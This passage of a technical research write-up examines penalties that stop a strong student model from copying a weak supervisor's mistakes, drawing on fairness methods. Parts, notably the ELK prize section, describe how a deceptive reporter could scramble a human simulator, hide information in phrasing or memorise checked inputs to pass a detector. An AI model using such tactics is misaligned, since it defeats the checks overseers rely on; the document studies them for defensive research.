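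H(W|Y) depends only on the supervisor and the questions, so the student can lower the estimate only by raising the adversary's loss. It can do this by leaking less information or by leaking it in a form the adversary fails to detect. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) calls this a fundamental problem with adversarial methods, since a quantity to be minimized should have an upper bound.

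### How the penalty moves an imitating student

The effect on individual inputs is easiest to see with a simple adversary. Suppose its log-odds for "the supervisor said yes" are a constant for each true class, plus k times the student's own log-odds for yes. With an imitating student, k is positive, because within each class a higher score makes a weak yes more likely. Let W be 1 for a weak yes and 0 for a weak no, and let q be the adversary's probability of a weak yes. The penalty then changes the student's log-odds for yes in proportion to

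−λk(W − q)

The sign depends only on the weak label. The penalty lowers the student's probability of yes when the label is yes and raises it when the label is no. The table shows this for the correlated student, with the average absolute value of W − q as the measure of force.

| True answer | Weak label | Inputs | Student's probability of yes | Direction | Average force per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
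| Yes | Yes | 400 | Falls | Away from the truth | 0.14 |
| Yes | No | 100 | Rises | Toward the truth | 0.55 |
| No | Yes | 100 | Falls | Toward the truth | 0.55 |
| No | No | 400 | Rises | Away from the truth | 0.14 |

On a yes-or-no task, a student that moves away from its supervisor's label moves toward the right answer if the label is wrong and toward a mistake if the label is right.

The force on each input is four times as strong where the supervisor is wrong, but there are only a quarter as many such inputs, so the two totals are equal. This holds whenever the adversary has its own constant for each class and fits the data as well as it can, because the differences W − q then add up to zero within the class. To a first approximation, the penalty therefore leaves the class average unchanged and moves the two groups toward each other. The result could be the independent student from the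 earlier example, which has 72 more correct answers than the correlated student where the supervisor is wrong and 72 fewer where the supervisor is right.

The penalty alone therefore gives no reason to expect higher accuracy. Any gain must come from combining it with the weak-label loss, which favors the most accurate student among those that satisfy the condition.

When the supervisor is wrong, the force is weakest if the student has copied the mistake, which is where one would most want it to be strong. In that case the adversary already predicts that the supervisor is wrong, and the force is only 0.20. When the student has not copied the mistake, the adversary predicts that the supervisor is right, and the force is 0.88. If the student becomes independent, k and the force both become zero. If it does better on the inputs its supervisor got wrong than on the rest, k turns negative and the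 penalty pushes it back toward the weak labels.

The weak-label loss opposes the penalty on every gold input because it always moves the student toward W, and λ determines which of the two is stronger. Suppose the correlated student gives 90% probability to each of its answers, and both losses use the same inputs. On a copied mistake, the penalty is stronger once λ exceeds about 0.65, and the student starts to move toward the truth. On an input that both models got right, the penalty is stronger once λ exceeds about 1.1, and the student starts to move away from the truth. The useful range in this example is fairly narrow, and it shifts with the number of gold labels. With 10,000 weak labels, 200 gold labels and λ = 1, each gold input counts 50 times as much in the penalty as in the weak-label loss. Researchers usually find a suitable value by trial, and Han and colleagues searched from 0.001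 to 1,000.

### The income experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their update on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the goal. The predictor was a logistic regression. The adversary first sharpened the prediction ŷ by multiplying its log-odds by a learned factor of at least 1, which let it respond to the yes-or-no decision as well as to the probability. It then computed a weighted sum of three terms and a constant:

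w₁s + w₂sy + w₃s(1 − y) + b

Here s is the sharpened prediction and y is the true label, which is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise. The terms containing y let the adversary weight the prediction differently in each class.

Overall accuracy on the test set fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The error rates changed as follows:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
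| False positives | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Neither of the remaining differences between women and men was statistically significant. The predictor was right about 249 fewer people, 191 of them women. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.4% for women, but only from 82.6% to 82.1% for men.

At first, training ran into local minima, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues got better results by setting the penalty's weight, α, to the square root of the number of steps taken. To keep training from diverging, they made the predictor's step size inversely proportional to the number of steps. They describe adversarial training in general as touchy.

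The adversary's form may have contributed to this drift, although Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this. The adversary has no term for the true label alone, so when s is close to 0 it must output nearly the same value for both classes. In the test data, men make up 85% of high earners and 61% of everyone else. An adversary that cannot represent this difference directly has to use the prediction to account for it, so it can penalize a predictor that already satisfies equalized odds. The problem would be more serious with weak labels. In the running example, the supervisor labels 80% of true yeses and 20% of true noes as yes, so the adversary needs a separate constant for each class.

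A drift toward demographic parity would do more damage in weak-to-strong training than it did here. If S had to be independent of W without conditioning on Y, the student would have to predict yes at the same rate on inputs with a weak yes and inputs with a weak no. In the running example, 400 of the 500 inputs with a weak yes are true yeses, compared with 100 of the 500 with a weak no. A student that predicts yes for 250 inputs in each group can get at most 350 right in each, and no other shared rate gives a higher total. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 70%, which is below the 80% of the supervisor it is meant to surpass.

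### Levelling down

The gap in false negative rates between women and men shrank from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, and about 95% of that change came from the men's rate rising. The predictor correctly identified two more high-earning women than before and 222 fewer high-earning men.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means equalizing a rate by making the better-served group worse off without benefiting the other group. One of their examples is a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. After its designers have improved detection for Black patients as far as they can, they could still close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk, but more cancers would then go undetected.

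They argue that levelling down is often the way to satisfy a fairness criterion with the least loss of accuracy. Changing a model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups contain such cases. Raising the worse-served group to the other's level would mean changing more confident predictions. When they ran a standard fairness toolkit on the Adult data under three criteria, it reached parity each time by improving one group's rate and lowering the other's. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues' analysis of computer-vision methods, in which most methods narrowed the gap while lowering average detection rates for every group.

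In weak-to-strong training, the better-served group consists of the inputs that the supervisor labeled correctly. The correlated student could equalize its error rates by getting 97% right in both groups, or by falling to 52% in both. Equal error rates are useful here only as a means to accuracy.

Levelling down is hard to avoid when the model can't use the inputs to correct its errors. In *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025) predicted forest cover from satellite data and used an adversary to make the prediction errors unrelated to the presence of roads. In a simulation, they made forest cover look too high on steep ground by swapping in data from greener places, so the model couldn't detect the error from its inputs. The adversary still removed the bias on average, but the model had to become less accurate for flat, well-forested locations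 to balance the errors.

Their results on real data were more encouraging. Raising the adversary's weight from 0 to 1 quickly eliminated the bias in the estimated relationship between roads and forest. The overall error rose when the main model was a logistic regression, as they had expected, but fell when it was a deep network. They suggest that the adversary reduced overfitting by acting as a regularizer. A strong pretrained student is more likely than a small model to have the features it needs to correct its supervisor, which is a reason to hope the method would work for such a student, but there is no experimental evidence here that it does.

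Researchers usually report only the gap between groups, and Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that this makes levelling down impossible to detect. A test of the conditional penalty should therefore report the student's error rate on held-out gold inputs for all four combinations of Y and W. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum acceptable rate for every group. For a student, this could mean requiring at least 80% accuracy in each supervisor-error cell, which gives no reason to lower accuracy anywhere else.

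### Adversaries that treat each true class separately

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* scores the adversary by adding its accuracies in the four combinations of Y and W and subtracting 2, which ties the score directly to equalized odds. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 2. The departure from equalized odds, Δ, is the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. For the correlated student, each gap is 0.97 − 0.52 = 0.45, so Δ is 0.90.

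The best adversary's score is at least Δ, because an adversary can always score Δ if it guesses W by either repeating or reversing the student's answer within each class. For example, an adversary that repeats the answer in both classes is right, among true yeses, on 97% of the inputs with a weak yes and 48% of those with a weak no. The figures for true noes are the same, so the four rates sum to 2.90 and the score is 2.90 − 2 = 0.90, which equals Δ.

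If the adversary receives only the student's answers and Y, its best possible score equals Δ. Training against it then amounts to adding Δ to the student's loss, so a separate adversary is unnecessary. In tests on ten new prediction tasks with health-insurance data, an adversary with access to the representation gave the fairest results on seven. An adversary that had only the output and the true label, like that of Zhang and colleagues, did about as well as a direct penalty on the gap.

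This score also gives the four combinations equal weight, whatever their size. In the running example, each combination in which the supervisor is wrong has 100 inputs and each of the others has 400, so an input that the supervisor got wrong counts four times as much as one it got right. Log loss counts every input equally, and the paper constructs an unbalanced dataset on which this misleads the adversary. The paper's own loss, based on absolute error, can be harder to optimize.

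Han and colleagues changed the adversary's structure instead of its score. Their adversary passes the representation through one layer that all classes share and another specific to the input's true class, then adds the results. This lets it detect different traces of the protected attribute in each class. They compared it with an adversary without the true label, one that received the label as an extra input, and a separate adversary for each class.

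One task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race, inferred from dialect, as the protected attribute. The other was to identify a person's profession from a biography, with gender and economic status as protected attributes. The fairness score is 100 minus a measure of how much correct identifications differ between groups. The table shows the fairest models that lost no more than 5% of accuracy on development data, with results averaged over five runs.

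| Adversary | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Without the true label | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| True label as an extra input | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One per class | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared and class-specific layers | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

Adding the true label as an extra input made little difference on tweets and, if anything, made biographies less fair. Both designs with class-specific parts did better. A larger adversary without the label did not match their fairness, so extra capacity does not explain the result. Han and colleagues prefer their layered design to separate adversaries, but the biography results do not clearly support this, and most of the differences are within the variation between runs. The layered design's accuracy was much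 steadier on tweets, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, compared with about 10 for the other three.

Treating the classes separately is easy when the student answers yes or no and the adversary receives only S. The adversary can fit one curve for true yeses and another for true noes, each with two parameters. The adversary's design matters more when it receives a representation with thousands of dimensions.

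### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent versions of adversarial training differ in what they give the adversary and when they apply the penalty. Sanford and colleagues give it the prediction error, calculated from the true answer, instead of the prediction and the true answer separately. This suits their purpose, but it enforces a different condition from independence given the true answer. A student could make 60 mistakes on the 800 inputs its supervisor got right and 60 on the 200 it got wrong, split evenly in each group between true yeses and noes. Each kind of error would then occur equally often with a weak yes and a weak no, so the adversary could not use the errors to predict W. The student would pass the test even though it is right 92.5% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. An adversary for the conditional penalty needs S and Y as separate inputs.

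*Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) deliberately leaves out the true label and enforces demographic parity, arguing that wrong labels can distort equalized odds by any amount, while parity does not depend on labels. Demographic parity is unsuitable for weak supervision, but the paper's concern about wrong labels still applies to the gold subset. If the experts who provide the gold labels share some of the supervisor's misconceptions, those errors will be treated as true answers, and the student can copy them without penalty.

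*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) leaves the original model unchanged and applies adversarial training to a separate adjuster that corrects its predictions. A weak-to-strong version could first train the student on weak labels in the usual way and then train a small adjuster against the adversary. This would take less compute than running the adversary throughout a large student's training, but the adjuster could use only the information it receives from the finished model.

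*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the variant closest to language-model training. Reward models learn from human preferences and tend to pick up superficial biases, such as favoring longer replies. Li and colleagues train a second network to predict a known bias, such as a difference in length, from the reward model's final hidden states. They alternate between updating this network and the reward model, much as in the numbered steps above. They report less bias from length, flattery and formatting, and better results from chatbots trained with these reward models.

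This penalty also addresses the problem with lower bounds. It compares the log-probability that the second network gives to each example's actual attribute with the average it gives to attributes taken from the whole batch. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the difference is an upper bound on the leaked information. But the penalty is marginal rather than conditional, so it can also remove a legitimate connection, such as when a longer reply is better because it is more complete. A conditional version for weak labels would compare each input's W with those of other gold inputs that have the same true answer.

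## What the adversary can miss, and measures that can replace it

The adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on the leak, so a student whose leak the adversary fails to detect looks the same during training as one that leaks nothing. Training also makes undetected leaks more likely, because each update moves the student toward outputs that this particular adversary decodes poorly.

### How the penalty can reach zero while dependence remains

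An adversary can miss a leak if its form is too simple. Suppose that, among the 500 true yeses of the running example, the student gives yes a probability of 70% on the 100 inputs that the supervisor got wrong. For the 400 that the supervisor got right, the student gives 60% on half and 80% on the other half. The exact probability then always reveals the weak label, so S leaks all 0.722 bits within this class. But the student's average is 70% in both groups, so an adversary whose log-odds are a linear function of S cannot lower its loss by using S, and its estimate of the leak is zero.

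*A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022) uses a measure that would detect this pattern, the maximal correlation of S and W. This is the highest correlation between any transformation of S and any transformation of W. It is 0 only if the two are independent, and in the example it is 1. Two neural networks learn the transformations, and for equalized odds each true answer has its own pair of networks and its own penalty weight. The estimate can also be too low, because badly trained networks give a correlation below the maximum.

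An adversary of the right form can still lag behind the student. In a simplified model, consider examples with the same true answer. Let d be how often the student says yes when the weak supervisor says yes, minus how often it says yes when the supervisor says no, and let a be the slope that the adversary has learned for this difference. In each round, a rises by half of the previous d, and d falls by half of the previous a. Starting from d = 0.40 and a = 0, the next four values of d are 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and −0.18, while a climbs to 0.60. Because a is still large when d reaches zero, d keeps falling and the student begins to contradict its supervisor. The slope then falls and eventually turns negative, which pushes the student back. A measurement taken as d crosses zero would show no dependence, even though training has not settled.

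In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to produce image representations that hide an attribute such as a person's gender. In an appendix on the pitfalls of adversarial training, they warn that an encoder may learn to fool its adversary without removing the information, and that the two models can cycle however large the adversary is. Training the adversary to convergence before each encoder update does not prevent this. A neural adversary is sensitive to where information sits in the representation, so an encoder could move the information to another unit, then back once the adversary has adapted.

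To address this, they trained several adversaries at once and occasionally restarted some of them from scratch. They used five adversaries on colored digits, each with a 20% chance of a restart after every pass through the data, and ten on photographs of celebrities, each with a 33% chance. A single adversary was enough for the census income data. Grari and colleagues instead update the adversary several times for each update of the main model, and report that this makes training much more stable.

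These measures make a false zero less likely but cannot rule it out. A sensible precaution is to freeze the finished student and train new adversaries of several kinds on gold inputs held out from training. The student has had no chance to adapt to these adversaries.

### Reading outputs or activations

An adversary that sees only the student's answers can miss copying in one subject if errors in other subjects balance it. Suppose the supervisor is right on 400 of 500 true yeses and wrong on 100. Of these 500 questions, 52 are legal, and the supervisor gets 40 of them right and 12 wrong. The student copies the supervisor on every legal question. On the rest, it corrects all 88 of the supervisor's mistakes but makes 48 mistakes where the supervisor was right. The student is then right on 352 of the 400 questions the supervisor got right and 88 of the 100 it got wrong, which is 88% in both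 groups. This satisfies the independence condition exactly, so an adversary limited to S and Y can't detect the copying.

An adversary that reads the student's activations R could detect this, since the subject of a question is probably easy to read from them. But a good student may be unable to pass such a test, because activations that preserve enough of the input to rerun the supervisor also reveal the supervisor's output W, even if the student never used it (see the discussion of co-training).

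A student can lower this penalty by discarding the information or by storing it in a form that the adversary cannot decode. The second option may be easier to learn because the student has thousands of activations in which to store the information. An adversary that reads only the student's outputs avoids this problem but misses cases like the legal questions.

### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize

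The difference between outputs and activations mattered in a 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report information it contains even when people cannot check the answer. In the contest's main example, one model, the predictor, forecasts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

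Training might produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe. The two agree whenever the person would be right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. The simulator corresponds to a student that has learned to predict its supervisor's labels.

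The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts most of the 197 entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group of entries proposed training a reporter that would be useless for predicting what a person will believe.

Calvin McCarter's entry, which received an honorable mention, had an adversarial design. McCarter proposed training a separate human simulator to predict how people would answer and explain their answers. A detector would try to predict this simulator's activations from the reporter's activations, and training would penalize the reporter when the detector succeeded. McCarter chose activations because a deceptive reporter can easily keep information out of its answers. McCarter argued that it would be harder for the reporter to hide that it was running a simulation on real inputs.

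The Alignment Research Center's counterexample to this group of proposals is an obfuscated human simulator. Any reporter has more complicated versions that give the same answers but are hard to adapt to another task. The extreme case is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that scrambles a program so that its code is practically useless except for running it. Much simpler scrambling would defeat the concrete proposals. If simulating a person takes far less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler and faster than an honest translator. Training that favors simple, fast solutions could then produce the scrambled simulator, and a low penalty would not show which of the two it had produced.

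This is a worst-case argument. It describes a reporter that would pass the test, and gives no evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

A student cannot evade a penalty by scrambling its activations if the penalty reads only its yes-or-no answers and accounts for the truth. For example, a student that always gives its supervisor's label has an error rate of 0% where the supervisor is right and 100% where it is wrong, and gold labels make it possible to compare these rates. The Alignment Research Center notes that proposals of this kind need a definition that distinguishes predicting human behavior from reporting well, and suggests using questions on which people are uncertain. On a gold subset, the definition is whatever predicts the supervisor's label W beyond what the true answer Y already explains.

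The other half of the counterexample still applies, because a penalty on answers can leave the simulator in place. A student could answer the gold inputs correctly, perhaps by memorizing them, and use its simulator everywhere else. The protection also weakens when the student outputs more than a yes or no, as in the example with probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%.

### Replacing the adversary with two rate differences

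When S, W and Y each have two values, the two rate differences that make up Δ, one for each true class, capture all the dependence that an adversary reading the student's outputs could find. A training program can compute them directly by sorting the gold inputs into the four combinations of W and Y and averaging the student's probability of yes in each. Within each true class, it then subtracts the average where the weak label is no from the average where it is yes. If the student's answer is sampled according to its probability, these averages are its expected rates of yes. The penalty can be the sum of the two squared differences. Unlike an adversary, this calculation can't lag behind the student or cycle, but the averages will be noisy when there are few gold inputs.

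In the earlier example, the adversary pushed less than a quarter as hard on a mistake the student had copied as on one it had avoided. The direct penalty pushes the student's probability equally hard for every input in a combination, so it treats copied and avoided mistakes alike. Its push is four times as strong where the supervisor was wrong as where it was right, because the group where it was wrong is a quarter of the size.

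Comparing averages does not reveal every difference between two sets of probabilities. The student with 60%, 70% and 80% would incur no penalty here either, but the leak does not change its answers, because it answers yes every time.

### Constrained optimization

A penalty requires someone to choose its weight. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the user choose how much dependence to allow, then looks for the classifier with the fewest errors within that limit. Within each true class, each group's rate of yes answers may differ from the rate for the whole class by at most ε. The correlated student answers yes to 88% of the true yeses. Its rate is 9 percentage points higher where the weak supervisor answered yes and 36 points lower where it answered no, so the student would break both limits at ε = 0.05.

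Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Attach a price to each limit. With two groups and two classes there are eight prices, because each of the four rates has an upper and a lower limit. They start out equal.
2. Convert the prices into a cost for each possible answer on each training example, and train the classifier that minimizes the total cost.
3. Measure the new classifier's rates. Raise the prices of the limits it breaks relative to the rest.
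4. Repeat until changing either the prices or the classifier would bring almost no improvement. The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each new input.

The penalty weights serve the same purpose as the adversary, but the algorithm calculates them directly from the measured rates. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the result comes close to the lowest error possible within the limits. The guarantee for each limit is looser when its combination of group and class has fewer examples. In tests on four datasets about income, repeat offending, bar exams and occupations, the method matched or beat the alternatives, usually with little loss of accuracy.

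With only two groups, two numbers, one for each true class, can replace the eight penalty weights. A researcher can then try a grid of values and keep a single classifier. Within each class, the adjustments to the loss must balance across the two groups. Among the true yeses of the running example, raising the student's loss for answering yes by δ where the supervisor answered yes requires lowering it by 4δ where the supervisor answered no, because the second group is a quarter of the size.

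The method accepts other objectives besides error on true labels, so a weak-to-strong version could minimize disagreement with the weak labels. The costs on a true yes would then be:

| Weak label | Cost of answering yes | Cost of answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (supervisor right) | δ | 1 |
| No (supervisor wrong) | 1 − 4δ | 0 |

If δ is below 0.25, the supervisor's label has the lower loss in both rows. Between 0.25 and 1, the true answer has the lower loss in both. Above 1, the opposite of the supervisor's label does, so training levels the student down by pushing it toward mistakes where the supervisor was right.

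In the middle range, the method becomes training on gold labels. Each true yes is weighted in proportion to the difference between its two losses, which is 1 − δ where the supervisor was right and 4δ − 1 where it was wrong. At δ = 0.4 both differences are 0.6, so all true yeses count equally, as they do in training on the gold subset. Larger values of δ give more weight to the supervisor's mistakes. The same holds for true noes, with yes and no swapped.

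Step 2 is a complete training run, and the algorithm may need many of them, which would take a lot of compute with a large student. Adjusting the penalty weights during a single run would take less compute, but the proof does not cover that. The original method is also limited to yes-or-no tasks. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two possible answers.

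### Resampling the weak labels

Another approach is to compare the student's data with data in which independence holds by construction. Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, give every training example a dummy attribute, drawn at random from the distribution of the real attribute among examples with the same true answer. In the running example, where the attribute is the weak label, a true yes would get a dummy label of yes with probability 0.8 and no with probability 0.2. The draw doesn't depend on the student's output, so the output is independent of the dummy label given the truth. They prove that the output is also independent of the real label given the truth exactly when the joint distribution of output, label and truth is the same with real labels as with dummy ones.

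For the correlated student, the 500 true yeses divide as follows:

| Student | Weak label | Real count | Expected count with dummy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 388 | 352 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 | 88 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 48 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 48 | 12 |

The student shares 48 mistakes with its supervisor, four times as many as with the dummy labels. With counts this simple, the dummy labels are unnecessary. They are more useful when the output is a long list of probabilities, because almost any method of comparing two datasets can then serve as the penalty.

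Romano and colleagues train a neural network to distinguish real triples from dummy ones. This network is still an adversary, so the earlier problems can return. To steady the training, they add a penalty on the difference between the output's covariance with the real attribute and its covariance with the dummy. This penalty needs no adversary, but it can miss dependence when a positive dependence in one class cancels a negative one in the other.

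One of their experiments shows how much equalizing errors between groups can increase the overall error. They simulated a population that was 90% majority group, in which the best possible model would predict equally well for both groups, and fitted a linear model. Ordinary training gave a typical error of 1.79 for the majority and 4.96 for the minority. Their penalty changed these to 3.35 and 3.07, and raised the overall error from 2.29 to 3.33. On real data about medical use and crime rates, where the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, their method did a little better than maximal correlation and the adversary of Zhang and colleagues. They found the settings of all these methods hard to tune automatically.

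The dummies can also be used to test any student for dependence after training. The test uses half of the held-out gold inputs to train a model that predicts the student's output from W and Y. On the other half, it compares the model's accuracy using the real weak labels with its accuracy using many fresh sets of dummies. If accuracy is higher with the real labels than with any of 999 dummy sets, the p-value is 0.001. A poor prediction model makes the test less likely to detect dependence but does not cause false alarms. A high p-value is weak evidence of independence when there are few gold inputs.

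### Kernel measures

Kernel methods compare distributions through a fixed formula for how similar two data points are, so they don't need a second model trained alongside the student. Veitch and colleagues used one such measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), in their clothing-review experiments. The MMD is the largest difference between two samples' average values for any function in a broad family of smooth functions. For a conditional penalty on a yes-or-no task, one can compute the MMD between the student's outputs where the weak supervisor said yes and those where it said no, separately for each true answer. Unlike a difference in average probability, the MMD can detect the student that gives 60%, 70% and 80%.

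This becomes difficult when Y takes many values, such as a score from 0 to 100, because hardly any two inputs in a training batch will share the same true score. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, designed a measure called CIRCE for such cases. Earlier kernel measures had to re-estimate the relationship between the student's output and Y at every step, because the student keeps changing. CIRCE needs only the relationship between W and Y, which stays fixed. In the notation used here, it works as follows:

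1. Before training, use a held-out set of gold inputs to estimate the expected weak label for each value of Y.
2. Subtract this expectation from each actual weak label. The remainder is the part of W that Y does not explain.
3. In each batch, measure how strongly the student's output varies together with these remainders, and add the squared result to the student's loss.

In the running example, the expected weak label for a true yes is 0.8, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The remainder is 0.2 where the supervisor was right and −0.8 where it was wrong. Counting the student's own answers in the same way and multiplying them by the remainders gives an average of

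(388 × 0.2 − 52 × 0.8) / 500 = 0.072

for the correlated student. The independent student has 352 and 88 in place of 388 and 52, and its average is exactly 0.

The full measure replaces these simple products with kernel features of W, Y and the student's output. Pogodin and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently rich features, the measure is zero if and only if the output and W are independent given Y.

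The estimate in step 1 uses up gold labels. Even in favorable cases, the error it contributes shrinks only with about the fourth root of the number of held-out inputs, so halving that error takes about 16 times as many inputs. On a yes-or-no task, the estimate consists of two averages, and there is little reason to use CIRCE.

### Penalties in reward models

In the closest use of a conditional penalty found so far in language-model training, a known superficial cue takes the place of the weak label. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added MMD penalties to reward models built on Llama-3 8B, an open language model, and then used each reward model to train a chatbot. The unconditional penalty makes the reward model's outputs similar whether or not the cue is present. The conditional penalty does this separately for the replies people chose and those they rejected.

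In their test of sycophancy, each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the chosen reply with 80% probability and the rejected one otherwise, so it marked the better reply about as often as the supervisor in the running example is right. After training, they generated 50 replies to each test prompt. Averaged over three training runs, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts without a penalty, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

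This large difference favors conditioning, but the user's tentative answer was always correct in the training template, so the test measured a verbal habit rather than a willingness to agree with falsehoods.

Results on customer and film reviews were less consistent. Wang and colleagues altered three datasets so that all the positive reviews mentioned one concept, such as food, and trained models to predict whether a review was positive. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept. The absolute bias score is 0 for an unbiased model.

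| | No penalty | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: accuracy | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Yelp: bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB: accuracy | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| IMDB: bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon: accuracy | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |
| Amazon: bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty left the least bias on all three datasets, but on film reviews (IMDB) it also lowered accuracy by 16 points. The paper leaves this trade-off to future work. The penalty may have been too strong there, since Veitch and colleagues saw a model collapse for that reason. In a further test on discrimination by race, gender and age, the unconditional penalty reduced the average bias coefficient from 0.121 to 0.058, while the conditional penalty reduced it only to 0.084.

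Their causal argument supports only the unconditional version, though they also tried the conditional one as a variant. They condition on human preferences, which the same cue may have influenced. A gold label should not be affected by the cue.

### Where an adversary is still worth training

Direct measures become awkward as the number of possible answers grows. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that kernel alternatives compare groups only in pairs, whereas one adversary can handle many categories at once. If a supervisor chooses among 50 answers, a kernel measure has to compare 1,225 pairs for each true answer.

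An adversary is easiest to justify when the models write free text. Suppose the student and its supervisor both write solutions to mathematics problems. A program can extract the final answers and compare the student's error rate when the supervisor is right with its error rate when the supervisor is wrong. This comparison will miss a faulty step that appears in both solutions if the student's final answer is still correct. An adversary that reads the student's solution and a correct one, and predicts what the supervisor wrote, might detect that step. A language model could fill this role.

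Such an adversary could also respond to wording unrelated to mistakes. The Alignment Research Center observes that a reporter can convey a lot of information by varying the phrasing and syntax of an answer without changing its meaning. Contest entrants suggested removing this information or asking questions with few possible answers. In weak-to-strong training, a program could paraphrase the student's text before the adversary receives it, and apply the rate differences to the final answer.

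Sampled text blocks the gradient, as a rounded yes or no does, so the adversary's loss would have to enter the student's training as a reward in reinforcement learning. Also, with open-ended problems, hardly any two gold inputs share the same Y, so counting cannot measure how uncertain W is given Y. A second model would have to estimate this uncertainty by predicting the supervisor's text from the correct solution alone. The estimated leak is then the second model's loss minus the adversary's. This estimate is no longer a lower bound, because a poor second model makes the leak look larger than it is.

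## Why an honest student can fail the test when some inputs are harder than others

An honest student, meaning one that has learned none of its weak supervisor's mistakes, can still be wrong more often where the supervisor is wrong, because the same inputs may be hard for both models. This shared difficulty makes the student's answer S depend on the supervisor's answer W even given the true answer Y. The conditional penalty applies whether that dependence comes from shared difficulty or imitation.

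Suppose there are 20,000 inputs, half easy and half hard, in the same proportions whether the true answer is yes or no. The supervisor errs on 5% of the easy inputs and 35% of the hard ones. The student errs on 1% and 23%, respectively. Within each half, the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's.

| | Supervisor wrong | Student also wrong | Supervisor right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
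| Easy | 500 | 5 (1%) | 9,500 | 95 (1%) |
| Hard | 3,500 | 805 (23%) | 6,500 | 1,495 (23%) |
| All | 4,000 | 810 (20%) | 16,000 | 1,590 (10%) |

Overall, the student errs twice as often where the supervisor is wrong as where it is right. This is because 87.5% of the supervisor's mistakes are on hard inputs, compared with 41% of its correct answers.

The accuracies are 80% and 88%, as in the running example. An ideal adversary that sees only the honest student's answers and Y extracts about 0.01 bits about W, far less than the 0.17 bits it gets from the correlated student. But in training the adversary sees the student's probabilities. A well-calibrated student gives its answers 99% probability on easy inputs and 77% on hard ones, so the adversary can tell which inputs are hard, and the leak rises to 0.11 bits. The student could reduce the leak by giving its answers the same probability on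 every input, but its probabilities would then be less useful.

### Why varying difficulty makes errors coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the general result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the output. The usual calculation assumed that the programs would fail independently.

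Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers. Let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x.

1. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs.
2. Two programs chosen independently both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)².
3. On a random input, they therefore both fail with probability E[θ²].

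The excess over independence is

P(both fail) − P(one fails)² = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

One example is a pair of coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

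The variance of θ(x) is zero only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input. A task can therefore be very hard without creating any dependence, as long as its inputs are all equally hard. When failures are rare, small variations can matter a great deal. In one illustration, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A vote among five programs then reduces failures about 100-fold, while the independence assumption predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold.

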